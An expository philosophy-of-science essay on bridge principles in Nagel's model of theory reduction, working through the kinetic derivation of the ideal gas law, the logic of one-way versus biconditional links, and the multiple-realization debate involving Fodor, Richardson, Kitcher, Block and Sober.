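# Bridge principles between higher-level and lower-level properties in theory reduction

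## What is theory reduction, and what do bridge principles do?

Theory reduction explains one scientific theory by showing that its laws follow from the laws of another, usually one about smaller things. In the standard example, from nineteenth-century physics, James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann derived laws about the heat and temperature of gases from assumptions about moving molecules. Philosophers have since asked whether chemistry reduces to physics in the same way, or classical genetics to molecular genetics, or psychology to neuroscience.

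In each pair, the higher-level theory contains the laws to be explained, and the lower-level theory supplies the explanation. The two often differ in vocabulary. Thermodynamics, the science of heat, has laws about temperature, but the basic laws of mechanics concern masses, positions, velocities and forces, and do not contain the word "temperature". Deriving a law about temperature from mechanics therefore requires a further statement, called a bridge principle, that links a term of the higher-level theory with terms of the lower-level theory. Those who take the link to be a law of nature call it a bridge law.

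Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961) gave the account of reduction that most later writers either repair or attack. Nagel had published a first version of this account in 1949. He defines reduction as the explanation of a theory, or of a set of experimental laws, by a theory usually devised for some other domain. He calls the higher-level theory the "secondary science" and the lower-level theory the "primary science".

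Nagel's model treats reduction as explanation by deduction. It parallels the deductive-nomological model of explanation, which philosophers associate mainly with Carl Hempel. In that model, one explains a fact by deducing it from other truths, at least one of which is a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* gives the example of a falling body, whose acceleration one explains by deducing it from Newton's laws and a description of the starting conditions. A reduction explains a law in the same way.

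The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* also describes a practical merit of deduction. If the premises of a valid deduction are true, so is its conclusion. So if the lower-level theory, the bridge principles and any further assumptions are all true, the higher-level law is true as well, and scientists have a reason besides its past success to keep using it.

Rudolf Carnap and Otto Neurath, members of the Vienna Circle, wanted to translate every statement of science into one common language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism* traces this project to their worry that specialists were losing touch with one another. In 1956, John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed a looser test, in which the lower-level theory must explain every observation that the higher-level theory explained and must be the more powerful of the two. The oxygen theory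 of burning passes this test against the phlogiston theory, which it replaced. But the test does not connect the contents of the two theories, so passing it does not explain why the older theory worked as well as it did. Nagel's model requires that connection but does not require translation.

### Shared and different vocabularies

Some reductions need no bridge principle. Galileo studied bodies falling near the earth, which was then a separate subject from the motions of the planets. Newton's mechanics and theory of gravitation later covered both. This reduction raised no special logical puzzle, because the laws of falling bodies use no concepts that Newton's theory lacks. Nagel calls such reductions homogeneous and sets them aside.

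Nagel is interested in the heterogeneous cases, where the higher-level theory has terms of its own. He imagines a person who knows temperature only through a mercury thermometer. This person is baffled to hear that a substance melts at fifteen thousand degrees, since a mercury thermometer would vaporize long before that. The puzzle goes away once the person learns that temperature also affects electrical resistance and the currents of a thermocouple, so other instruments can measure it where mercury fails. The person then reads that the temperature of a gas is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules (their energy of motion), and that a single molecule has no temperature. This raises the question of what people mean when they call a glass of milk cold, since most of them know nothing about molecules.

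Nagel argues that each science fixes the meanings of its own terms by its own procedures, and that a reduction does not change what the higher-level terms already meant. For example, the measurements and laws of the science of heat fix the meaning of "temperature". The claim that temperature corresponds to molecular energy goes beyond that meaning, so the reduction has to include it as a premise.

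Not every word in a science needs such a link. The important ones name kinds, which are properties that figure in the laws of some science and support predictions about new cases. For example, temperature is a kind, so a physicist who has found how the pressure of one sample of helium changes with temperature can predict what the next sample will do. Being in the laboratory on a Tuesday is not a kind, because it appears in no law and knowing that two samples share it doesn't help predict what either will do. Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974), a famous attack on reductionism, gives a strict requirement for reduction: whatever appears in the if-part or the then-part of one of the higher-level science's own laws must also appear in some bridge law. The links may pass through intermediate sciences, so psychology could be linked to physics through neurology and biochemistry.

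### Deriving the gas law

Nagel's worked example is the Boyle-Charles law for ideal gases:

pV = kT

Here p is the pressure of the gas, V is its volume, and T is its absolute temperature, measured in kelvins from absolute zero. k is constant for a given mass of a given gas. Experimenters can establish this law with gauges and thermometers, without assuming anything about what gases consist of.

The derivation starts by assuming that a gas consists of a very large number of perfectly elastic spheres, equal in mass and tiny compared with the distances between them. They obey Newton's laws and exert forces only when they hit one another or the walls. Because nobody can track every molecule, the derivation adds a statistical assumption. Roughly, each molecule is equally likely to have any combination of position in the container and velocity, subject to limits such as the total energy of the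 gas. Finally, the derivation treats pressure as the average effect of the molecules' impacts on the walls.

Nagel skips the arithmetic, but a simple version is short. Picture a cubical box with sides of length L, and a molecule of mass m that moves towards one wall at speed u. It bounces straight back, which transfers momentum 2mu to the wall, and it returns after a time 2L/u. Its average force on the wall is the first quantity divided by the second, or mu²/L. Dividing by the wall's area, L², gives a pressure of mu²/V. Now add up the contributions of all the molecules. Most of them move at an angle, and only the part of their motion at right angles to the wall counts. Since no direction is special, that part accounts on average for a third of the squared speed. Each molecule's kinetic energy is half its mass times its squared speed, so the sum comes to

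pV = 2E/3

where E is the total kinetic energy of the molecules. (Nagel's text calls E the mean kinetic energy, but the equation holds only for the total.)

This is a result about pressure, volume and energy. It has the same left-hand side as the Boyle-Charles law, and the comparison suggests what is missing. Add the postulate

2E/3 = kT

and the gas law follows at once, by putting kT in place of 2E/3. The postulate is the bridge principle.

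For one mole of gas, about 6.02 × 10²³ molecules, k is 8.314 joules per kelvin. If a thermometer reads 300 K, or about 27 °C, the postulate converts this temperature into an energy E of 3/2 × 8.314 × 300, or about 3,741 joules. By the mechanical result, pV is two thirds of E, or about 2,494 joules. If the container holds 0.025 cubic metres, the pressure is 2,494 divided by 0.025, or about 99.8 kilopascals, slightly below normal atmospheric pressure.

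Without the postulate, the calculation fails at its first step because the thermometer reading cannot be converted into an energy. Someone who already knew that E was 3,741 joules could still work out the pressure using mechanics alone. If the gas is warmed to 330 K in the same container, the Boyle-Charles law predicts a pressure of about 109.7 kilopascals. The mechanical theory alone predicts nothing from this change, because it does not specify how much energy corresponds to an extra 30 kelvins. All its premises could be true in a world where the energy of a gas grew with the square of its temperature, and in that world the gas law would be false.

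The example also shows the two logical forms that a link can take. A conditional is a statement of the form "if A, then B". It rules out only A without B, so "if something is a whale, it is a mammal" is true even though most mammals are not whales. A biconditional, "A if and only if B", joins two conditionals, one in each direction. The temperature postulate is an equation, so it supports conditionals in both directions. For a mole of ideal gas, it implies an upward link, from the lower level to the higher, that if the molecules' total energy is 3,741 joules, the gas is at 300 K. It also implies a downward link, that if the gas is at 300 K, the total energy is 3,741 joules. The pressure calculation used the downward link, since it began with the thermometer. Philosophers dispute whether a bridge principle must always run in both directions.

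### Why the derivation needs a link

Nagel insists on the postulate because of a rule of logic. Apart from some irrelevant exceptions, a term can appear in the conclusion of a valid deduction only if it appears in the premises. Suppose that pV = kT followed from mechanical premises that never mention temperature. Those premises would not restrict what T stands for, so the argument would remain valid if any other quantity replaced temperature. The same premises would then also imply that pV equals k times the container's age in days. But a container at 300 K is hardly ever exactly 300 days old, so the two conclusions would contradict each other for almost every gas, and a consistent theory cannot imply both.

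The conclusion of a valid inference can contain a term that is absent from the premises, but only if the term is idle, meaning that any other expression of the same grammatical type would do equally well in its place. In *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, Pigden (1989) gives the example that if tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. Pigden is defending David Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is", and treats it as one case of a general truth about logic, that you can't get out of a valid inference what you haven't put in. Nagel discusses inferences of this sort in a long footnote. He points out that if the gas law followed from kinetic theory in this way, so would its denial. "Temperature" is not idle in the Boyle-Charles law, because replacing it with "age in days" makes the law false.

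Nagel argues that even everyday inferences that seem to need no linking statement rely on one. The inference from "Smith's shirt is red" to "Smith's shirt is coloured" has the unspoken premise that whatever is red is coloured, which goes unnoticed because nobody would deny it.

A better objection is that physicists may now define temperature as molecular energy, so the derivation needs only that definition and no further postulate. Nagel grants that anyone may redefine the word, but the Boyle-Charles law is about temperature as the classical science of heat understood it. After the redefinition, the derived sentence looks like the old law but means something else. To recover the law that the experiments supported, one must add that bodies with a certain temperature in the old sense also have the corresponding temperature in the new sense, and no definition guarantees that. Nagel's reply seems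 right, and it does not depend on whether the postulate is a factual hypothesis or a convention, which Nagel thinks can vary with how a physicist sets out the theory.

Nagel sums up the requirement in two formal conditions. Connectability requires that, for every term found only in the higher-level theory, some assumption relate what the term signifies to what lower-level terms represent. Derivability requires that the higher-level laws follow logically from the lower-level theory and these assumptions. Derivability implies connectability, because the deduction could not go through without the links. The reverse does not hold in general. For example, a physicist could accept that 2E/3 = kT but could not derive the gas law without the molecular assumptions that yield pV = 2E/3.

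The theory of light fits the same pattern. As Hüttemann and Love describe the case in *Reduction*, physicists established that light waves are a certain sort of electromagnetic radiation. This link apparently allowed them to deduce the wave theory's account of how light propagates from Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism.

The statistical assumption, like the bridge principle, goes beyond Newton's laws. Nagel classes it among the more specialized postulates of the lower-level theory, which physicists can vary while keeping the general laws of motion. Sticker (2026), in *The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation*, objects to this kind of classification. His main case is Boltzmann's attempt to derive the growth of entropy, a quantity that, according to thermodynamics, never decreases in an isolated system. Boltzmann had to assume that the velocities of molecules are statistically independent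 before they collide. Newtonian mechanics works equally well forwards and backwards in time, as Josef Loschmidt pointed out in 1876, so it cannot supply an assumption that favours one direction. Sticker concludes that such additions belong to neither theory and form a separate "bridge theory". The classification does not affect the validity of the gas-law derivation, since the conclusion follows from the same premises either way. It does affect the claim that thermodynamics reduces to mechanics, which Nagel himself calls a loose way of speaking.

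### When a derivation is an achievement

The formal conditions alone are easy to satisfy. For example, the gas law follows validly from the premises "Jupiter has moons" and "if Jupiter has moons, then pV = kT". We learn nothing about gases from this derivation, because our only reason to believe the second premise is that we already believe the gas law. The temperature postulate raises the same suspicion. Nagel arrives at it by comparing two equations and asking what would make them agree, so the derivation could hardly fail. He says that kinetic theory would be "dead wood" if it yielded only the Boyle-Charles law.

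He therefore adds nonformal conditions. There must be evidence for the premises, even if nobody knows for certain that they are true. Kinetic theory meets this condition well. The proportions in which substances combine gave chemists evidence for molecules, and evidence from bodies other than gases had long supported Newton's laws.

A reduction should also unify. Classical thermodynamics assumes the gas law and the law of entropy separately, while statistical mechanics yields both. Nagel is more impressed by a connection between constants. The k in the gas law depends on Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of gas. Physicists can calculate that number from thermal measurements, from the jittering of small particles suspended in a fluid, and from the structure of crystals, and the answers agree closely. This agreement is the best answer to the charge that the postulate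 was devised only to recover one law. If it had been, there would be no reason to expect a constant from gas experiments to fit a count of molecules obtained without using gases.

Finally, the lower-level theory should improve on the higher-level one by adding new laws or correcting old ones. For example, when kinetic theory accounts for the size of molecules and the attraction between them, it yields van der Waals' law, which describes real gases better than the Boyle-Charles law does.

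These further conditions bear on a common complaint that Nagel's model is too liberal because it allows any auxiliary assumptions. Colin Klein, in *Reduction without reductionism* (2009), replies that the complaint at most damages Nagel's view that explanation is deduction and does not affect connectability. The Jupiter argument supports him, because its flaw is that the deduction explains nothing, and banning linking statements would not fix that. Others doubt that the model describes much of science. Kaiser, in *Why It Is Time to Move Beyond Nagelian Reduction*, grants that Nagel's defenders can answer several of the old objections, but argues that biologists do not work with theories and the logical relations between them in the way the model requires. Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, argue that the model is still the right analysis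 of how theories relate. Kaiser's objection is strongest where a science has few explicit laws to derive, and has little force in the case of the gas law.

Nagel also warns against treating reduction as a relation between things or their properties. Critics of his day argued that psychology cannot reduce to physics because a headache is plainly not an arrangement of particles in the skull. In Nagel's view, one settles the question by asking whether the laws of an explicitly stated psychology follow from an explicitly stated physics, with suitable links, rather than by examining headaches. If the laws do follow, the headache has an explanation but is just as real.

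Whether one theory reduces to another can then change as the theories change. Thermodynamics reduces to the statistical mechanics that Boltzmann helped build, but not to the mechanics of 1700, which had no suitable assumptions about molecules. Nagel adds that a reduction can be possible but not worth the effort. For example, botanists who have yet to classify their plants may gain little from a physical and chemical theory of life.

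## Must a bridge principle run in both directions?

The temperature postulate runs in both directions, but Nagel does not require this of every bridge principle. Where the link is a factual hypothesis, he allows the lower-level state to be either sufficient for the higher-level state or both necessary and sufficient. A condition that is only sufficient links a lower-level property P to a higher-level property F, but not F back to P, because other conditions may also guarantee F.

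In a footnote to the same passage, Nagel warns that upward links may be too weak. If the only link has the form "if P, then F", P cannot replace F in a law, so the higher-level science "will not in general be deducible" from the lower-level one. The footnote is consistent with the main text, because upward links can satisfy connectability without satisfying derivability.

### What biconditional links guarantee

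Nagel credits Kemeny and Oppenheim with showing that biconditional links make every higher-level law derivable. Suppose something is F if and only if it is P, and G if and only if it is Q. Since F and P apply to the same things, as do G and Q, we can replace F with P and G with Q in the higher-level law "all F are G". The translated law, "all P are Q", which Nagel calls L', is true if the original law is true.

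If the lower-level theory already implies L', the original law follows from the theory and the links. If it does not, scientists can add L' to the theory as a postulate. The enlarged theory still contains only lower-level terms, and the original law now follows from it and the links.

In the gas example, replacing kT with 2E/3 turns the gas law into pV = 2E/3. The molecular assumptions already imply this equation, so nothing needs to be added to them. If they had not implied it, physicists could still have adopted it as a postulate about molecules, but their only evidence would have been experiments on the pressure and temperature of gases.

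Nagel doubts that such a reduction would be satisfactory, because L' might have good empirical support and still add almost nothing to what the lower-level theory explains. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, has the same worry about adding "images" of higher-level laws to a lower-level theory. If physicists had to do psychology to find out which basic laws to add to physics, deducing the psychology from those laws afterwards would not be very illuminating. Biconditional links therefore guarantee a deduction, but it may explain very little.

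### Which link each part of a law needs

A law can also be derived without substitution. Suppose again that the higher-level law is "all F are G", and that the lower-level theory implies "all P are Q". The higher-level law follows if there is a downward link from F to P and an upward link from Q to G, even if neither link holds in reverse. Anything that is F is P by the downward link, so it is Q by the lower-level law, and therefore G by the upward link.

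Suppose the higher-level law is that every locked door stays shut when someone pushes it. The lower-level theory, which is about steel bolts, implies that if a door's bolt sits in the frame, the bolt presses against the frame when someone pushes the door. To derive the law, we need the downward link that every locked door has its bolt in the frame, and the upward link that any door whose bolt presses against the frame stays shut. The derivation works even though a wedge can also keep a door shut with no bolt pressing on anything.

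Now suppose that both links run upward. Any door with its bolt in the frame is locked, and any door whose bolt presses against the frame stays shut. The premises then imply that every door with its bolt in the frame stays shut, but not that every locked door does. An electromagnet can lock a door that has no bolt, and the premises could all be true even if that door swung open at a push. In general, a thing that is F but is not P, Q or G makes "all F are G" false. It cannot make any of the premises false, because each premise applies only to things that are P or Q.

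There are four combinations of links:

| Link for F | Link for G | What follows, given that all P are Q |
|---|---|---|
| downward (F to P) | upward (Q to G) | all F are G |
| upward (P to F) | upward (Q to G) | all P are G |
| downward (F to P) | downward (G to Q) | all F are Q |
| upward (P to F) | downward (G to Q) | nothing about whether F things are G |

The law follows only from a downward link for its if-part and an upward link for its then-part. Nagel's list of factual links therefore has a gap. It includes lower-level conditions that are sufficient, and ones that are necessary and sufficient, but omits those that are merely necessary, which supply the downward link needed for the if-part. The direction also matters outside derivations. An upward link lets us infer the presence of F from the presence of P, but we need a downward link to infer the absence of F from the absence of P.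 The same difference affects what passed and failed tests can show.

Whether a link is labelled upward or downward depends on how one words the law. "Every locked door stays shut" is equivalent to "no locked door opens". The upward link for staying shut is that if the bolt presses against the frame, the door does not open. This is equivalent to the downward link for opening, which is that if the door opens, its bolt is not pressing against the frame. A law of the form "no F is G" therefore follows from "no P is Q" through two downward links.

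### Terms that occur in several laws

Sciences often use the same term for the outcome in one law and the condition in another, and such a term needs links in both directions. Suppose every door in a building is locked after closing time. To derive this from facts about bolts, we need an upward link from those facts to "locked". The law that locked doors stay shut has "locked" as its condition, so deriving it requires a downward link from "locked" to facts about bolts.

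However, the links need not involve the same lower-level property. Perhaps a motor drives every bolt 20 millimetres into the frame at closing time, and any door whose bolt is at least that deep is locked. Perhaps every locked door in the building also has its bolt at least 10 millimetres deep, which is enough to hold it. Both laws then follow, although neither minimum depth is both necessary and sufficient for a door to be locked. The links don't settle whether a door is locked if its bolt is 15 millimetres deep.

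Together, the two links imply that every bolt at least 20 millimetres deep is at least 10 millimetres deep, which is trivially true. With the figures swapped, they would imply that every bolt at least 10 millimetres deep is at least 20 millimetres deep. A bolt 15 millimetres deep in the building would then make one of the links false. An upward link and a downward link for the same term always jointly imply a statement of this kind that contains only lower-level terms. Scientists can check that statement without first settling what the higher-level term applies to.

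Deriving even a whole set of laws therefore doesn't strictly require a biconditional. But a biconditional can be used for a term wherever the term occurs, so one doesn't have to examine each law separately.

A downward link also needs to hold only for the things the law is about. The gas law concerns ideal gases, so it doesn't matter to the derivation that temperature corresponds to something else in other materials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* points out that even a vacuum, which contains no molecules, can have a temperature.

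### Links between quantities

For laws that relate quantities, a bridge principle is often a function that assigns a higher-level value to each lower-level state. Let s be the complete micro-state of a gas, meaning the position and velocity of every molecule. The temperature is then T = f(s), where f adds up the molecules' kinetic energies and converts the total into kelvins. Indefinitely many micro-states yield the same temperature, so f has no inverse, and nobody can work out each molecule's position and velocity from a reading of 300 K.

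The gas law follows even if the only links run upward, from micro-states to temperatures. Suppose that half the molecules in a container have 1 unit of energy each and the other half have 5. In a second container with the same size and number of molecules, every molecule has 3 units. The average is 3 in both, so by the postulate the temperatures are equal. The mechanical result pV = 2E/3 depends only on the total energy, so the pressures are equal too. The derivation requires only that any two micro-states with the same temperature also have the same value of pV, so there is no need to recover the micro-state from the temperature.

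Other properties of a gas fail this test. If a chemical reaction requires molecules with at least 4 units of energy, half the molecules in the first container could react and none in the second could, although the temperatures are equal. To derive a law that gives the rate of this reaction at each temperature, physicists need an assumption about how the energy spreads among the molecules, in addition to the temperature postulate and Newton's laws.

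The gas law relies on a downward link from a temperature to a range of micro-states. The function f assigns a temperature to every micro-state the gas can be in, so a gas at 300 K must be in one of those to which f assigns 300 K. This range has a short description in the lower-level vocabulary because it contains just the micro-states with a certain total energy, but other ranges may not have such a simple description.

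### The dispute over one-way links

Many philosophers have nevertheless attributed a stricter requirement to Nagel. *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* sets out the textbook version, in which every concept found only in the higher-level theory must have a lower-level concept that applies to exactly the same things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on scientific reduction, Nagel's bridge principles are most commonly presented as biconditionals. Jaworski (2002) notes that Nagel required only conditionals, but that philosophers commonly assume the links must be biconditionals or identity statements.

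The difference matters to a famous argument about the mind. Hilary Putnam observed that people, birds, reptiles and octopuses seem able to feel pain, though their nervous systems differ greatly. This would be a case of multiple realization, in which things share a higher-level property but differ in the relevant lower-level properties. Putnam and Fodor concluded that psychology does not reduce to a physical science. Fodor's version assumes that reduction requires links in both directions, and a human brain state cannot be linked to pain in both directions if octopuses feel pain without being in that state.

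Richardson (1979) replies in *Functionalism and Reductionism* that multiple realization is consistent with reduction as Nagel defended it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, Nagel's derivability condition requires only that lower-level conditions be sufficient for the higher-level ones. Multiple realization shows that no single physical condition is necessary for pain, but each of several conditions could still be sufficient. Richardson supports his case with an extended parallel between psychology and genetics, in which Mendel's laws of inheritance are the higher-level theory and molecular genetics is the lower-level one. The parallel will persuade only those who accept that Mendel's laws reduce to molecular genetics in this way, which philosophers also dispute.

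Richardson is right about connectability, since Nagel explicitly allows sufficient conditions as links. But sufficient conditions do not in general satisfy derivability, as Nagel's footnote makes clear. For example, suppose it is a psychological law that any creature in pain tries to get away from the cause. Neuroscientists find a human brain state that is sufficient for pain, and show that it leads to nerve activity that is sufficient for trying to get away. With these upward links, they can derive that any creature in that brain state tries to get away, but they cannot derive anything about an octopus whose pain involves a different state.

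Richardson also argues that "plurality of function", in which one physical state plays different roles in different systems, is no obstacle to reduction. It threatens the upward link because the state alone is not sufficient for any one of the roles. One could repair the link by adding the surroundings to the condition, so that the state counts as pain only when it has certain connections to the rest of the nervous system. The link is then longer, but it is still a link to lower-level terms.

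Patricia Kitcher's *How to Reduce a Functional Psychology?* (1980) grew out of her comments on part of Richardson's work. A functional psychology defines mental states by their causes and effects. As Richardson quotes her, Kitcher holds that the case for its irreducibility rests largely on the claim that neurophysiology could not, even in principle, explain what it explains. The pain example suggests one way to make this claim precise. The psychological law applies to both people and octopuses, and a derivation that covers only human brains does not explain why it holds for both.

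In his rejoinder, *How Not to Reduce a Functional Psychology*, Richardson accuses Kitcher of holding science to the philosophical ideal that reduction should leave us with fewer basic concepts, and so fewer kinds of things to believe in. He argues that scientific reductions do not leave us with fewer concepts and should not be expected to, but are still reductions of the classical type. Kitcher continued the exchange in *Genetics, Reduction and Functional Psychology* (1982).

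Richardson's point about economy seems right. If F and P always go together, a scientist can write P in place of F and stop using F, but an upward link does not allow this. Nagel's reductions do not require anyone to give up the higher-level terms, so the lack of a replacement is no objection to one-way links. The octopus problem remains however many concepts psychologists keep, because upward links from human brain states do not imply a law about every creature in pain.

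### Explaining cases and explaining laws

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two claims that Sober (1999) separates in *Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*. The first is that a lower-level science can explain every individual occurrence that a higher-level science can explain. The second is that lower-level laws can explain every higher-level law.

Upward links are often enough to explain a single occurrence. Suppose Anna burns her hand and pulls it away. A neuroscientist who knows that Anna was in the relevant brain state can explain why that state led to the nerve activity that moved her hand. An upward link from the nerve activity then yields the conclusion that she tried to get away, and an upward link from the brain state to pain adds that she was in pain. The explanation doesn't assume that everything in pain is in the same state as Anna, so the neuroscientist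 could give a different one for each octopus in pain.

Explaining the law takes more, because the law also covers creatures that nobody has examined. Richardson's position is therefore a strong defence of lower-level explanations of particular cases, but Kitcher's doubt has more force when we want to explain the general law. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists Richardson and Sober among those who challenge the assumption that reduction requires identifying the kinds of one science with those of another. That assumption can be false even if derivations need some downward links, since the bolts in the building had links in both directions without any matching kind.

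In *Reduction without reductionism*, Klein defends connectability as Nagel formulated it, and argues that it suits cases where the lower-level science needs a complex representation of the things the higher-level science describes. This supports treating connectability and derivability as separate conditions. Requiring biconditionals makes connectability partly duplicate derivability, and it excludes derivations that would otherwise succeed. Sarkar (2015), in *Nagel on reduction*, also defends Nagel's acceptance of either conditionals or biconditionals, and concludes that the objection from multiple realization is misplaced.

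Klein accepts that, on this permissive view, whether one science can explain another depends on how scientists formulate both at a given time. This fits Kemeny and Oppenheim's procedure, in which a law that does not follow from today's theory may follow tomorrow because someone has added L'. Klein thinks that more reductions may succeed than philosophers had supposed, but that there is then nothing useful to say about reductionism as a general doctrine.

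Van Riel (2011), in *Nagelian Reduction beyond the Nagel Model*, argues that Nagel's official model conflicts with the more careful remarks about reduction that he made while developing it. If so, we cannot tell from the footnote alone what Nagel thought a bridge principle was. The footnote shows that upward links do not permit substitution in a deduction, but it does not show that a biconditional would be enough for reduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on scientific reduction notes that a biconditional can be true merely because two properties happen to occur together, which is a reason to think it would not be enough.

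Defenders of one-way links can still try to recover the general law by collecting more such links. Suppose they find upward links for human pain, octopus pain and every other sort, and show for each sort that the creature tries to get away. They also need the premise that the list is complete, because otherwise some further creature might be in pain and stay where it is. Block states this premise explicitly in a schematic example, where he supposes that a higher-level property has only two possible realizers. Given this premise, anything with the higher-level property must have one realizer or the other. That is a downward link, but to an "either-or" property instead of a single state, and critics of reduction doubt that such a property belongs in a bridge law.

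## Does multiple realization rule out bridge laws?

Fodor is the best known of these critics. He argues in *Special Sciences* that economics and psychology can be about a wholly physical world without reducing to physics. By a "special science" he means any science other than basic physics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* gives arguments of this kind much of the credit for a decades-long consensus that psychology does not reduce to a physical science.

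### Money and Gresham's law

Fodor says that reducing a law of a special science to physics requires a biconditional linking each of the law's two terms to a kind that physics recognizes, and a law of physics connecting those kinds. This is the familiar pattern of substitution, except that the links must also be laws, so they must hold for things that could exist as well as for things that do. Fodor admits in a note that many philosophers of science accept a weaker version of reductionism, but he suspects that many of the weaker versions have the same basic defect.

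His example is Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. If shops must accept full-weight and debased silver coins at the same face value, people spend the debased coins and hoard the others. Suppose the law is true. It is about monetary exchanges, so reducing it to physics requires a physical kind that includes all monetary exchanges and nothing else. But some people have paid with strings of wampum (shell beads), and others pay with dollar bills or by signing a cheque. A physical description that covered all these events would be a long list joined by "or", and such a list is very unlikely to pick out a kind that appears in the laws of physics.

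Fodor imagines an immortal "econophysicist" who waits until history ends and then completes the list of physical forms that monetary exchanges have taken. The resulting biconditional would be true, but it would not be a law, because a law also has to cover money that people could have used but didn't. If some island community had paid its debts in painted stones, those payments would have been monetary exchanges too, and they are not on the list.

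He expects the same trouble in psychology, both because nervous systems differ and because a machine with no neurons might have some of the states that psychologists study. He doesn't claim to have proved any of this. He accepts that money could turn out to match a physical kind, though he thinks that would be "an accident on a cosmic scale".

All of this is compatible with money and minds being physical. Philosophers call a single event a token and a kind of event a type. Token physicalism is the claim that every event the sciences cover is a physical event. For example, each purchase is a physical event, such as the movement of a hand holding a banknote. Type physicalism is the stronger claim that every property in the laws of any science is a physical property. Fodor accepts token physicalism and thinks many scientists became reductionists because they confused it with reductionism.

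Fodor argues that we could have good evidence that the tokens are physical even if the types did not match. Suppose that a neural event accompanies every pain, these neural events are of many different kinds, and neuroscientists can explain why all of them have the effects typical of pain. We would then have as much reason to identify each pain with its neural event as if the neural events had all been of one kind.

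### Fodor's weaker picture

Fodor proposes replacing the bridge laws with statements of the form "something is S if and only if it is P1 or P2 or ... or Pn". The list joined by "or" is a disjunction, and each of its parts, called disjuncts, is a physical kind with its own laws.

Suppose a door is locked if and only if its bolt is in the frame or its electromagnet is on. One set of physical laws explains why a bolt in the frame holds the door against a push, and a different set explains why the magnet does. Together, the two sets cover every locked door, although no single physical kind corresponds to being locked.

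Fodor denies that the disjunction is itself a kind. He accepts as laws that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates and that friction causes heat. It follows that whenever there is either sunlight on green plants or friction, there is either carbohydrate production or heat. This is true, but Fodor doesn't think anyone would call it a law, so combining laws in this way does not always produce another law. Since he takes kinds to be the properties that figure in laws, he concludes that "sunlight on green plants or friction" is not a kind, and he says the same about the disjunction for money. He concedes that one can reject this reasoning, but then one needs another account of what a kind is.

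This picture has the advantage of explaining why the laws of special sciences have exceptions. The original schema doesn't allow any, because a law that follows from exceptionless bridge laws and an exceptionless law of physics must also be exceptionless. But psychological laws clearly do have exceptions. For example, someone who fully intends to get up may faint instead, for reasons that are more physiological than psychological.

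Now suppose people also lock doors with thin wooden latches, which snap under a hard push. "Every locked door stays shut" then has exceptions, although the laws governing steel, magnets and wood have none. The exceptions arise because physical law does not connect one of the disjuncts, wooden locking, to staying shut. One could remove them by treating wooden locking and steel locking as unrelated kinds, but that would leave no general law about locks. Fodor thinks economists would lose their generalizations in the same way if they recognized a new kind of money for every material people pay with.

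Fodor concludes that special sciences exist because some important regularities hold among things that physics classifies differently, not because atoms and neurons are too small to follow one by one, as the usual explanation has it. Even if brains were visible from the outside, neurology might not have the kinds that psychologists need.

### Must a bridge principle connect kinds?

Fodor's conclusion assumes that a reduction must match kinds with kinds and that a mixed disjunction is not a kind. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, objects that the reasoning for the second assumption is nearly circular. On that reasoning, the disjunction is not a kind because it appears in no law, and statements containing it are not laws because it is not a kind.

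Block questions the first assumption by distinguishing laws from other statements that the laws guarantee. If it is a law that metals expand when heated, then the laws of nature also guarantee that every metal either expands when heated or is made of green cheese, but that statement is hardly a law itself. The laws likewise guarantee that something is in pain if and only if it satisfies the disjunction of all the physical states that could realize pain under those laws. The econophysicist's list failed because it left out merely possible money, but this disjunction includes every realization that the laws allow. Fodor still has to explain why such a link is not enough for a reduction.

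In *Disjunctive Properties* (2001), Lenny Clapp argues that some disjunctions are genuine properties because their disjuncts share causal powers. A bolt and an electromagnet, for example, both resist a push on the door. Sunlight on plants and friction share no such power, so Clapp can accept Fodor's verdict on that case without extending it to money or pain. But if the shared power is what explains, a reductionist needs a lower-level description of that power, which a list of the things that have it may not provide.

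Derk Pereboom and Hilary Kornblith argued in 1991 that disjunctive generalizations cannot be laws because they do not explain. If Mary walks down the street to buy an ice cream, we want to hear about her beliefs and desires. It doesn't help to learn that she was in physical state P1 or P2 or P3, and so on, and that anything in one of those states moves along a certain path. Jaworski (2002), in *Multiple-Realizability, Explanation and the Disjunctive Move*, agrees that this account of Mary is unsatisfying but disagrees about why. A list of exactly which of her neurons fired and which muscles contracted is just as unsatisfying, though it is not disjunctive. And it is not obviously unsatisfying to learn that she wanted an ice cream, or wanted to see the man who sells them, or thought that spies were watching her, though that explanation is disjunctive. So the trouble with the first account may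 be that it is physical. But if being physical stopped an account from explaining, no physical account would explain anything.

Jaworski adds that what counts as relevant depends on what we want to know, and that in a reduction we might want only a successful derivation. This argument is weaker than the first because a derivation can succeed and still explain very little, as the postulate added to the gas theory showed. A reductionist who settles for derivation therefore gives up part of what made reduction attractive.

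In *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, Sober (1999) asks why a derivation should fail to explain a law if it goes through the realizers one by one and states that the list is complete. He finds that such a derivation removes his sense of mystery, even though it is "peppered with the word 'or'". He also doubts that the ban on disjunctive laws is clear. The law that water at a certain pressure boils above 100 °C covers 101 °C, 102 °C and so on, and it avoids the word "or" only because we have a convenient shorthand for those temperatures.

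The obvious answer is that water boils by the same process at all those temperatures. Sober reports a related point that Fodor made later, that a disjunction may appear in a bridge law if it also appears in laws at its own level. Sober accepts that the cases differ, but sees no reason why the difference should prevent a disjunctive statement from being a law. He seems right that a derivation can explain a law case by case. But the derivation does not supply one mechanism common to all the cases, which some people asking why locked doors stay shut may want. Sober thinks the choice between a broad explanation and a detailed one is a matter of taste, since science aims at both.

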